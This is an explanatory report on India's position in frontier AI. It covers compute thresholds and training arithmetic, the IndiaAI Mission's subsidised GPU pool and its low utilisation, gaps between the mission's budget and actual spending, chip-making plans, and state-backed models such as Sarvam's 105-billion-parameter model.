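# India's role in frontier AI: compute, researchers and safety governance

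## What frontier AI requires and where India started

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, and no Indian developer has trained one. But India's universities train many AI researchers, and its government hosted the global AI summit of February 2026. At that summit, Sam Altman, who runs the American company OpenAI, said that 100 million people in India use ChatGPT every week (Padmanabhan, *‘India well positioned to lead and shape AI’, says Sam Altman*, 2026).

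California law offers a more measurable standard for frontier AI than the vague "most capable". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on September 29, 2025. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the act defines a frontier model as one that is general in its output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes to the model.

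*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) uses the same 10^26 line to sort countries. It defines an AI middle power as a place that has no developer above the line but still matters as a market, a regional rule-maker or a participant in international talks. Even France and Canada fall in this group, because outside estimates put their best-known developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, below the line. India also fits the definition.

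The threshold is a rough tool. Regulators use it because models trained with more computation tend to score better on benchmarks, and the European Union has set its own at 10^25 operations. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and models, warns that a fixed threshold catches more and more models as training runs grow, so regulators will have to either oversee more models or raise the threshold.

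### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, developers run text through the model, measure how far its predictions were from the real text, and adjust the parameters to shrink the error. They repeat this many thousands of times with new batches of text. After training, the model answers users with its parameters fixed, which is called inference.

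The two have different costs. By the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, running one token (a word or a piece of a word) through a model takes about two operations per parameter. Training takes about six, because the step that works out the adjustments costs twice as much as the prediction itself. So:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a seventeenth of the SB 53 threshold. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula includes only the active parameters.

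Inference therefore uses more compute (chips and running time) than this first round of training once users have put about three times as many tokens through the model as it was trained on. A popular product reaches that point quickly, so a country can use enormous amounts of compute without training any models. Much of India's demand is of this kind.

### Measuring compute

The main type of AI chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it relies on published specifications. It works less well for inference, which depends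 heavily on memory and the links between chips.

An H100-equivalent measures capacity. A GPU-hour, one GPU used for one hour, measures use. To get from GPU-hours to operations, multiply the chip's peak speed by the time and then by the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves, typically 30–50%. The reference page *Hardware Assumptions and Units* lists the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of peak:

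1 H100 GPU-hour ≈ 989 × 10^12 × 3,600 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 operations

Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 70 million GPU-hours, or roughly 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. Training with 8-bit numbers takes about half as many GPU-hours, because the H100 processes them twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

Capacity figures can refer to chips that have been announced, bought, installed or put into use, and years may pass between announcement and use. Epoch AI's sales figures count chips that have reached the buyer but may not yet be running in a data centre. Most headline figures for India refer to announced capacity.

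### Chips, electricity, data, people and money

Chips are the scarcest input, and few places make them. American firms design most of the advanced ones, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce them (Singh and Sengupta, *Sovereign AI*, 2025). A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which put the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Ownership is also concentrated. Of the AI compute added since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and about 18% in all other countries combined, according to customs and production data in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, as of October 2026.

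Frontier AI also requires electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, and by a further factor, about 1.14 for AI data centres in 2023, for cooling and other losses. The total is close to 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, so the 29,000 GPUs in the example above would need about 42 megawatts continuously, a modest load for a national grid. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York state uses at its peak.

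Leading models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, and one set of projections cited by Stanford HAI suggests that the supply of good human text will run out between 2026 and 2032. Text generated by other models has not yet made up for the expected shortage in the first, largest phase of training. Careful data selection can still help a lot. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an American model trained on closely filtered data, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. India's harder problem is that many Indian languages have little text online. In Singh and Sengupta's model, data and compute are complements, so each is worth more to a country that has more of the other.

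The knowledge of how to use all this is mostly in people's heads. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code, so outsiders cannot simply copy their methods. In the same survey, the United States had 50 notable models that year, China 30 and South Korea five. The chart covers only selected countries, so India's absence from it proves little. The survey also assigns each model to the country where its authors' institutions are, so an Indian graduate's work at a laboratory in California counts as American.

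Renting 70 million GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each would cost $140 million. Buying the hardware, including 29,000 H100s, would cost about $1.5 billion, assuming $30,000 per chip and Epoch AI's allowances for servers, networking and bulk discounts, though the owner can use it for years. Actual budgets are well above the rental figure because developers also pay for salaries, failed runs and experiments, and because the largest runs now go far beyond 10^26. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, companies above the SB 53 line spend hundreds of millions of dollars on their most advanced models. In 2026, Shaastra, the magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, put the cost of a single frontier model at more than $1 billion.

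### India before the IndiaAI Mission

Indian budgets use the units lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). Singh and Sengupta converted Rs 10,000 crore to about $1.14 billion in November 2025. At that rate, one crore rupees is about $114,000, and one lakh crore rupees, the unit used in the largest investment announcements, is about $11.4 billion.

India's first national plan for AI had little to do with frontier models. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* in June 2018 under the slogan "AI for All". It chose five fields where AI could do the most social good: health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. It also proposed new research centres and presented India as a place to develop applications that other developing countries could adopt. This approach was reasonable at the time, because large language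 models barely existed and nobody in government had reason to expect that a few very expensive general models would come to underlie most applications. India built some public compute in the following years, including the AIRAWAT supercomputer, which ranked 75th in the world in 2023 according to *IndiaAI Compute Capacity*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies.

On June 7, 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in New Delhi at an event organised by the *Economic Times*, an Indian business newspaper. Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist and former head of Google's business in India, asked him whether an Indian startup could build a foundation model, a general model that others adapt to many tasks. His example, as Analytics Drift quoted it, was a team of three very good engineers with $10 million each instead of $100 million. Altman replied that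 it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", and then that "it's your job to like try anyway". He added that he believed both things.

People repeated the first half of the answer much more widely than the second. C. P. Gurnani, then head of the Indian IT company Tech Mahindra, wrote on Twitter that he accepted the challenge. Dixit's *'Taken out of context'* (2023) reports Altman's reply that people had taken the remark out of context and that he had meant competing with OpenAI on $10 million. At the same event in Delhi, Altman had also said that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea", according to Phartiyal's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* (2023).

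The arithmetic supported Altman on the narrow point. At $2 per GPU-hour, a cheap rate for 2023, $10 million buys 5 million H100 GPU-hours, or about 7 × 10^24 operations. Outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, are around 2 × 10^25. The team would have had about a third of that, with nothing left for salaries, data or a failed first attempt, while OpenAI was already working on something larger. Even $10 million for each of the three engineers would have matched GPT-4's compute only in theory. The remark did not settle whether India needed to compete on those terms. On his next visit, in February 2025, Altman still thought that staying at the frontier was expensive, but he called training small models and reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) "doable", according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman clarifies AI cost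 remarks*. Just before that visit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported strong results at a fraction of the usual cost.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The government's answer came nine months after the Delhi event. On March 7, 2024, the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with an outlay of Rs 10,371.92 crore, about $1.2 billion, over a period that Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, gave as five years in an answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, or MeitY, is in charge, and a division of a ministry-owned company runs the mission day to day. PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, the official release, lists seven pillars:

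- Compute Capacity: at least 10,000 GPUs, built in partnership with private companies, and a marketplace for AI services and pre-trained models.
- Innovation Centre: Indian-built large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and models for particular critical sectors.
- Datasets Platform: one point of access to non-personal data for startups and researchers.
- Application Development Initiative: AI tools for problems that ministries and state governments put forward.
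- FutureSkills: more university courses in AI, and training labs in smaller cities.
- Startup Financing: funding for AI startups.
- Safe and Trusted AI: tools, checklists and frameworks for responsible use.

This list includes most of the inputs to a frontier model, but not electricity, which the Cabinet left to the power sector and private data centre companies. The release also contains no commitment to a frontier model. Its language about domestic capacity and "tech sovereignty" is compatible with much smaller models. The budget also suggests smaller models, since the outlay for all seven pillars over five years is about what Shaastra gives as the cost of training one frontier model. If MeitY had bought 10,000 H100s and used them all for a single training run, reaching 10^26 operations would have taken more than nine months. The plan was to share the GPUs among many startups and researchers.

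The 2018 aim of spreading AI widely survived into the mission, and Prasada was still using the phrase "AI for All" in December 2024. A newer concern was who would own the underlying models. Abhishek Singh, the mission's chief executive, said in February 2026 that India did not want AI to become "private infrastructure controlled by a few companies", as quoted in Fortune's *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit* (2026). The companies with the most compute are American and their closest rivals are Chinese, so it is natural to describe the field as a race between two countries. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, thought India rejected this description more confidently than any other country, according to *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. That does not show the description is wrong.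 India has users, researchers, a modest public budget and a seat at the international talks, but no frontier developer. What role does that combination give it, and does describing AI as a two-country race hide that role?

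## The IndiaAI Mission's shared pool of GPUs

Compute takes the largest share of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. In December 2024 Jitin Prasada gave the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, the first breakdown by pillar. *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute* (Agrawal, 2024) reported that Rs 4,563.36 crore (about $520 million) of the Rs 10,371.92 crore total, or 44%, was for GPUs. According to an internal ministry document described by the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024), the money was meant to provide enough capacity for growing local demand and affordable access in key sectors. India could achieve both aims without training a frontier model.

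Private cloud companies own and run most of these GPUs. The government approves the companies, sends them users and pays part of the bill. The GPU count that ministers quote is therefore the number that companies have offered.

### How the scheme works

On August 16, 2024, IndiaAI, the division that runs the mission, invited cloud companies to apply for approval, which Indian officials call empanelment. Nineteen companies applied and ten passed the technical review, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), an answer to the Rajya Sabha. IndiaAI then opened those ten companies' bids, which gave an hourly price for each type of chip they offered. The lowest bid for each type, known as L1, became the scheme's reference price. IndiaAI has since held further rounds so that providers can add newer chips and revise their prices.

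Startups, small businesses, researchers, universities and government bodies apply online through the IndiaAI Compute Portal, stating how many GPU-hours they need and how much subsidy they want. According to Akshita Singh's *India's AI compute race* (2026), officials check whether applicants are eligible and examine large requests more closely. Successful applicants rent the GPUs from one of the approved companies and pay the price minus the subsidy.

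The standard subsidy is 40%. Developers of foundation models can have their whole compute bill covered, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, which cited Moneycontrol. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, government bodies had 78, the most of any group, while startups and other small businesses had 46, early-stage startups 30, and academics 27, as IANS (2026) reported from a parliamentary reply.

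The pool contains many kinds of chip, and their prices differ by a factor of seven. The table gives the lowest bids for a single chip, taken from the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*, a government release of May 30, 2025.

| Chip | Maker | On demand (Rs per hour) | One-month rental (Rs per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Nvidia | 323.00 | 308.00 |
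| MI325X | AMD | 169.20 | 123.30 |
| MI300X | AMD | 168.22 | 165.05 |
| H100 (SXM) | Nvidia | 153.00 | 134.10 |
| Gaudi 3 | Intel | 153.00 | 134.10 |
| H200 (SXM) | Nvidia | 140.00 | 135.00 |
| A100 (80 GB) | Nvidia | 135.90 | 89.10 |
| Trainium | Amazon | 130.21 | 130.21 |
| Inferentia2 | Amazon | 79.60 | 79.60 |
| L40S | Nvidia | 67.50 | 49.50 |
| Gaudi 2 | Intel | 57.60 | 46.80 |
| L4 | Nvidia | 45.07 | 29.00 |

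The ministry counts Trainium, Inferentia2 and the two Gaudi chips as GPUs, though they are other kinds of AI processor. The L4 is a small inference chip that is poorly suited to training large language models.

Officials usually quote a single price of Rs 65 an hour (about $0.74), which is probably the average that users pay across strong and weak chips after the standard subsidy. In July 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, told the Lok Sabha that the average was about Rs 65 and that an H100 cost Rs 92, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. Rs 92 is 60% of the lowest H100 bid, Rs 153, which suggests that both figures are subsidised prices. veda.ng, a website that publishes analysis of Indian policy, instead treats Rs 65 as roughly the price of the weakest chips in the table, but this fits the numbers less well. The subsidised H100 costs about $1.05 an hour, compared with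 a global price that the government put at $2.50 to $3 in Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Revolution* (2025).

### GPUs offered, installed and used

The Cabinet asked for at least 10,000 GPUs in March 2024. By February 2025 the ten qualified bidders had offered 18,693, and on May 30, 2025, Vaishnaw announced a second round of 15,916. That brought the total to 34,333, because the first-round figure had fallen to 18,417. The total was 34,381, from 14 providers, in July 2025, and Prasada told the Lok Sabha in March 2026 that it was 38,231.

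After that, the reported totals differ. At the New Delhi summit on February 17, 2026, Vaishnaw promised another 20,000 GPUs "in the coming weeks", according to Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (2026). Press reports later put the total at 62,000, after 24,000 were added. But Outlook Respawn (2026) found in late July that the portal still listed just over 38,000, and that the government was aiming for 100,000 by the end of the year. The 38,231 figure is safer to use, since a minister gave it to parliament.

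All of these numbers count onboarded GPUs, which are those that approved providers have offered through the portal, whether or not they are installed or in use. Officials have not always made this distinction clear. In a March 2025 release, the government called the first 18,693 GPUs nearly nine times the capacity of the Chinese company DeepSeek. That ratio is correct only if DeepSeek's capacity is the roughly 2,000 GPUs it reported for one training run. The Indian figure covered all the GPUs that ten companies had promised, and the government said in the same release that 10,000 were available so far.

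Installation lagged behind the offers. MeitY said in February 2025 that 14,461 of the first 18,693 GPUs were on the bidders' premises and ready for use. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported from a review meeting on June 16 that about 17,300 were installed, although the number offered had nearly doubled since February. Two of the first ten companies, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had installed none, and pointed out that their deadline was August 7. Cyfuture had installed 4% of its GPUs, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. It had set many of the scheme's prices by making the lowest bid for every chip type it applied for in the second round, including the H100.

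Users were running about 22% of the GPUs that providers had committed to the pool, according to figures repeated by veda.ng from a letter IndiaAI sent to the providers, which *The Economic Times* obtained. The providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and users were running 7,418. About 20,500 GPUs were unassigned, and another 5,200 were assigned but idle.

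Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the underuse to long deployment times, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Akshita Singh's interviews suggest that GPUs are also underused because the scheme suits only some kinds of work. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, told her that training accounts for about 80% of the GPU-hours used, but that more than 60% of the startups applying want GPUs for inference. According to Kate, contracts are short, prices are uncertain, and a seven-day cap on leases makes even fine-tuning risky. On these terms, a 40% discount is worth little to a startup that runs a chatbot, because it needs GPUs every day for years at a predictable price.

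The pool's chips are better than its low use might suggest. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the first round included 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s. In the second, Yotta Data Services offered 8,192 B200s, each a little over twice as fast as an H100. These three types make up about two-thirds of the 34,381 GPUs counted in July 2025, and all of them can train large models. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads FSID CORE, an arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Akshita Singh that much of the available hardware suits inference better than frontier training. That may still be true of the hardware available to ordinary applicants, if the best chips are not yet installed or are already with the big model builders.

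The main problem for frontier training is that the chips are scattered. If all 38,231 GPUs were H100s working on one model, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 11 weeks. But a large training run needs its GPUs in one place or very close together, with fast links between them, and the pool's GPUs belong to more than a dozen competing companies. Even if they were all H100s, the pool would be only about 0.2% of the world total that Stanford HAI counted.

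### Approved money and spent money

The Rs 10,371.92 crore is a five-year ceiling, and the government sets the mission's actual funding in each annual budget. The Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank in Bengaluru, compared that ceiling with the annual budgets in a note on the 2026–27 budget. The mission spent Rs 19.24 crore in 2024–25, its first financial year (April to March). The finance ministry budgeted Rs 2,000 crore for 2025–26, later cut that to Rs 800 crore, and budgeted Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27.

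Tarry Singh (2026), in *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling*, adds the cash that actually reached IndiaAI, and the table combines the two accounts.

| Financial year | Budgeted (Rs crore) | Revised (Rs crore) | Received by IndiaAI (Rs crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 173 | 21.79 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | 379.15, up to February 9, 2026 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | – | – |

By February 2026, nearly two years after the Cabinet's approval, IndiaAI had received about Rs 401 crore, or 3.9% of the approved sum. Even if the mission spends its full revised budget for 2025–26 and its full budget for 2026–27, it will have spent about Rs 1,820 crore, or 18%, after three years. To reach the approved sum, it would then need more than Rs 4,000 crore in each of the last two years, about four times its 2026–27 budget.

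Spending has been slow partly because the state subsidises the hours that approved users rent, so idle GPUs cost it almost nothing. Tarry Singh puts more weight on procedure. The ministry had no ready way to pay foundation-model developers through equity stakes, milestone-based grants or cloud credits, and it had to work out the rules after announcing the mission. He does not think the slow spending shows a loss of ambition, but he expects later budgets to trim the total quietly if the pace does not change.

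The reports also mix up money promised and money paid. Takshashila writes that the compute pillar had disbursed more than Rs 1,100 crore in subsidies, over 85% for Indian generative models. The whole mission had received only about Rs 401 crore by then, so most of the Rs 1,100 crore must have been promised but not yet paid.

A 40% subsidy on the average bid of Rs 115.85 comes to about Rs 46 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the approved compute budget of Rs 4,563 crore would subsidise close to a billion GPU-hours if the mission spent it all, enough to keep all 38,231 GPUs running continuously for almost three years. Alternatively, the budget could cover nearly five times the full price of the 70 million H100-hours needed to train a 10^26-operation model. The pool's problems so far have been finding users and connecting chips, which a bigger budget would not have solved.

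### How much compute has the mission handed out?

In mid-2026 the government gave parliament a total in GPU-hours, a better measure of the scheme than the number of GPUs. Under the mission it had sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI (2026), in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. That is 9.318 million GPU-hours, very little compared with the size of the pool:

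9,318,000 ÷ (38,231 × 24) ≈ 10 days

To convert the hours to operations, assume generously that every chip is an H100, with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, and that it runs at 40% of that peak:

9,318,000 × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations

On these figures, all 237 projects together received about an eighth of the compute that SB 53 sets as the threshold for a single frontier model.

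The reported total of GPU-hours for all 237 projects is probably wrong, or at least incomplete. In 2025 Sarvam AI, a startup the government had chosen to build an Indian language model, received 4,096 H100s from Yotta. The compute cost Rs 246.71 crore, of which the subsidy covered Rs 98.68 crore. The allocation was for six months, according to veda.ng's summary of press reports. That is about 17.9 million (179 lakh) GPU-hours, nearly twice the reported total. The price is consistent with six months, since it works out to about Rs 138 per GPU-hour, close to what providers were bidding for H100s.

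The subsidy figures suggest the same. In May 2026, IndiaAI's portal page *Number of Our Users* listed Rs 1,325.87 crore in subsidy allocated so far. Divided among 9.318 million GPU-hours, that would be more than Rs 1,400 an hour, about ten times the full hourly price of an H100.

There are two plausible explanations. The total might leave out the companies building foundation models, which took most of the subsidy, or someone might have confused lakh with million. If the true figure were 93.18 million GPU-hours, the subsidy would average Rs 142 an hour, which is believable if most of it went to foundation models with full support. That many hours would also equal about ten months of continuous use of the 12,638 GPUs that IndiaAI had assigned. ANI's report of an earlier reply, *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), also gives 93.18 lakh, so a typing error by one reporter is unlikely. Confusion between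 the units seems more likely to me than an incomplete total, but my only evidence is this arithmetic.

If it is right, the mission has sanctioned about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than the SB 53 threshold, but split them among hundreds of projects, none of which would have come near the threshold. Sarvam's six months work out at about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold, even if every hour had gone into one successful run. That is close to outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. This allocation is enough to train a respectable large model from scratch, and Sarvam trained one with 105 billion parameters.

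### Chips or data?

The datasets pillar receives Rs 199.55 crore, according to Elets eGov's *IndiaAI Mission*. Compute receives 23 times as much. Nishant Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, thinks the government has its priorities backwards. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), he starts from a standard test for subsidies, which is whether the thing would happen without public money. Computing gets cheaper every year because large companies compete to make it cheaper, whether or not India pays them. Chips also wear out or go out of date within several years.

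Data in Indian languages, by contrast, is getting scarcer. Machine-written text is filling the web, and rare words and minority languages are the first to disappear from it. Much of India's knowledge exists only in speech, and no later spending can recover it once the last fluent speakers of a language die. Privacy rules are also making large collections more expensive to assemble. Sahdev would keep subsidising compute but spend any additional money on paid recordings, on scanning court records, radio archives and theses, and on settling who owns the data that public services produce.

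I find the argument for spending the next rupee on datasets rather than GPUs convincing, mostly because of the figures on use. When four-fifths of the GPUs are idle, adding more will not help many people. Moving just 5% of the compute budget to datasets would more than double the datasets budget. Subbarao, who works at a research institute, makes a similar point: "50,000 H100s will not save you" if there is too little Indian-language text to train on. India's public data platform, AIKosh, held 7,541 datasets in February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau, but the number of datasets is a poor measure of how much good training text they contain.

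Sahdev's case is weaker where he writes as if the state had bought the GPUs and would be left with scrap. Under the original scheme, the state rents them by the hour, and the private owners bear the loss as the chips age. Falling prices also do not help everyone who needs compute now. Matching last year's models quickly gets cheaper, but building the best models keeps getting more expensive, so a developer who waits for cheaper chips stays behind.

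Defenders of the subsidy mostly argue that it makes experimenting cheaper. Nagar (2025), in *Vaishnaw*, reports that the minister told the Rajya Sabha the shared facilities were cutting development costs. Kate criticises the scheme but thinks it works well for universities, developers of Indian-language models, and government projects that must keep their data in the country. These users have little money and would struggle to pay for foreign cloud services in dollars. They are also the most likely to produce the language data that Sahdev wants, though a corpus of village speech is of limited use to a university that cannot afford to train a model on it.

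People also disagree about how to share out the GPUs. Hari Balaji of the consulting firm EY wants India to concentrate them on "a few deserving players", because frontier models benefit so much from scale. Subbarao would give every researcher in Indian languages and AI safety a basic allocation with little paperwork, give startups with a public purpose a first allocation, and then give more to those who show results. The mission has approved hundreds of small projects, but most of the subsidy has gone to a few model builders.

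### Selling the spare capacity

Cloud companies plan to run their GPUs at full capacity and recover the cost within three years, according to Outlook Business, so a GPU that sits idle for a year loses a third of the time planned for recovering its cost. In October 2026 officials told Business Standard that the government would probably encourage providers to sell compute to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates, which would be higher than the scheme's prices. The providers had asked for this. One senior official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and that sales abroad would keep the companies profitable until Indian demand grew.

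Selling capacity abroad makes sense for the providers and may keep some of them in the scheme, but a pool created to solve a shortage of compute in India may end up serving customers elsewhere. Indian demand could still grow. In March 2026 Abhishek Singh, who heads the mission, said India might need up to 200,000 GPUs as AI spreads to millions of users (Priyadarshini, 2026, *MeitY's Abhishek Singh*). If the providers sign long contracts abroad before that happens, Indian users could find the best GPUs taken.

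The government is also changing how it buys GPU time. In the latest round, for 10,000 new GPUs, it plans to buy five years of time from the winning companies in advance and allocate it to applicants over time. This fixes the providers' main problem, since a guaranteed customer makes it easier for them to raise money. But it moves the risk of idle chips to the state, which will pay even if nobody applies. Sahdev's warning about ageing hardware applies much better to this arrangement than to the old one, because in 2031 the state will still be paying for GPUs bought in late 2026, which will by then be far behind the newest chips.

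The new arrangement could also be expensive. Running ten thousand GPUs for five years takes 438 million GPU-hours, which would cost roughly Rs 5,000 crore at the average bid of about Rs 115 per GPU-hour. That is more than the budget for the whole compute pillar. It is also about Rs 1,000 crore a year, which is the entire mission's budget for 2026–27. Longer contracts lower prices. In the May 2025 bids, an AMD MI325X cost Rs 169.20 an hour on demand and Rs 85.50 on a twelve-month contract. But even at half the average price, the purchase would take about half of the mission's current yearly budget.

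### A larger fund and Indian-made chips

In September 2026 politicians and commentators were discussing an additional National Frontier AI and Compute Fund of Rs 20,000 crore (about $2.3 billion), nearly twice the size of the IndiaAI Mission. The word "frontier" in its name implies a more ambitious goal than any in the 2024 release. In principle, the fund could cover the roughly $1.5 billion of hardware needed to reach 10^26 operations in 100 days, if most of the money went into a single cluster.

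Jagran (2026), a Hindi daily, reports K. B. S. Sidhu's demand that Punjab receive a fair share of the fund for AI in farming and water management and for models in Punjabi. These are reasonable uses of public money, but if every state gets a share, no single site will have enough GPUs for a frontier run. The mission's budget for one year was also cut from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore, which is a reason to wait for the yearly budgets before counting on the full amount.

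India is spending much more on making chips than on renting them. Stan's *India pledges $20 billion to boost chips and smartphones* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Cabinet approved $13.3 billion for Semicon 2.0, the second phase of India's semiconductor programme. By August the programme had approved 12 projects with a total investment of Rs 1.64 lakh crore (about $19 billion), and three had begun commercial production, according to ANI. The best known is Tata's Rs 91,526 crore chip plant, which TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* also covers.

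India's planned chip plants will not supply AI processors for the pool in the next few years. Tata plans to make chips at 28 nanometres and larger, which suit cars, appliances and power control. TSMC makes the H100 on a 4-nanometre-class process, several generations ahead. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea, and difficult packaging to join the memory to the processor. Indian plants could realistically supply simpler server parts, such as power-management chips, and test and package less demanding chips. That would build skills and reduce some imports, but Indian developers would still need foreign GPUs.

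In March 2025 the government also set a target of developing an Indian GPU in three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030. Designing one is more realistic than manufacturing one, because a designer can hire a foreign factory, as Nvidia does. India could then design a chip for its own needs, perhaps a cheap one for inference in Indian languages, and keep more of the profit. But TSMC or Samsung would still have to manufacture it, and Indian engineers would have to write software good enough for developers to give up Nvidia's.

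For now the government depends on the same suppliers as everyone else. In March 2026 the ministry noted that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". The state owns some AI hardware and has ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second, for a government data centre in Delhi. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, the system will match about 1,100 H100s, roughly a quarter of the number Sarvam rented.

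## Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model and other state-backed models

Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, rented 4,096 H100s from the shared pool after winning a public competition. In January 2025 the IndiaAI Mission invited startups, universities and companies to propose foundation models for India, and by the end of April it had 506 proposals, according to IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models*. Expert committees compared the proposals on innovation, technical feasibility and fit with India's languages, according to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*. The official terms from NeGD (2025), the government's e-governance division, also covered cost and commercial prospects.

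The government chose Sarvam in April 2025 and three more startups in May. Sarvam and Soket AI each planned a 120-billion-parameter model. Gnani AI proposed a 14-billion-parameter voice model, and Gan AI a 70-billion-parameter model for generating speech, according to *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model*. In September 2025 the government chose eight more developers, Aryan reported in *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs*, including the IT company Tech Mahindra, whose former head had accepted Altman's challenge in 2023, and BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay.

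In July 2026 Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha that the mission was backing 20 proposals, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones (Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*). Five were already public, according to Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*. The same 12 teams are building all 20 models.

### What the government gives and what it gets

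The government gives the teams grants and compute credits as they reach agreed milestones. Reports disagree about how much of the compute bill the government covers. The Press Information Bureau (PIB) put it at up to 25%, while Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* reported a plan to cover all of it. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said the discount was 40% and that the money went to the cloud providers, according to Kanchwala's *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. Sarvam's subsidy was 40% of its bill, but PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) describes the full bill of Rs 246.72 crore as support for the company.

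In return, the government can use the models for public purposes. Abhishek Singh said in early 2025 that developers could sell their models but that the state would keep "full autonomy to use it for public good", as quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. The government may also become a shareholder. In June 2026 *The Economic Times* reported that the government would hold about 1–2% of Sarvam, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Sarvam had given the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must turn into shares. The government expected them to convert during a $300 million funding round that valued the company at about $1.5 billion.

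The size of the stake may indicate whether the state thinks it paid for the subsidized portion of the compute or all of it. The subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore, about $11 million, would buy 0.75% of a $1.5 billion company, while the whole compute bill, about $28 million, would buy 1.9%. The reported range fits the whole bill better, but debentures often convert at a discount, so the subsidy alone could also produce a 1% stake. The state could not direct the company with a stake of either size.

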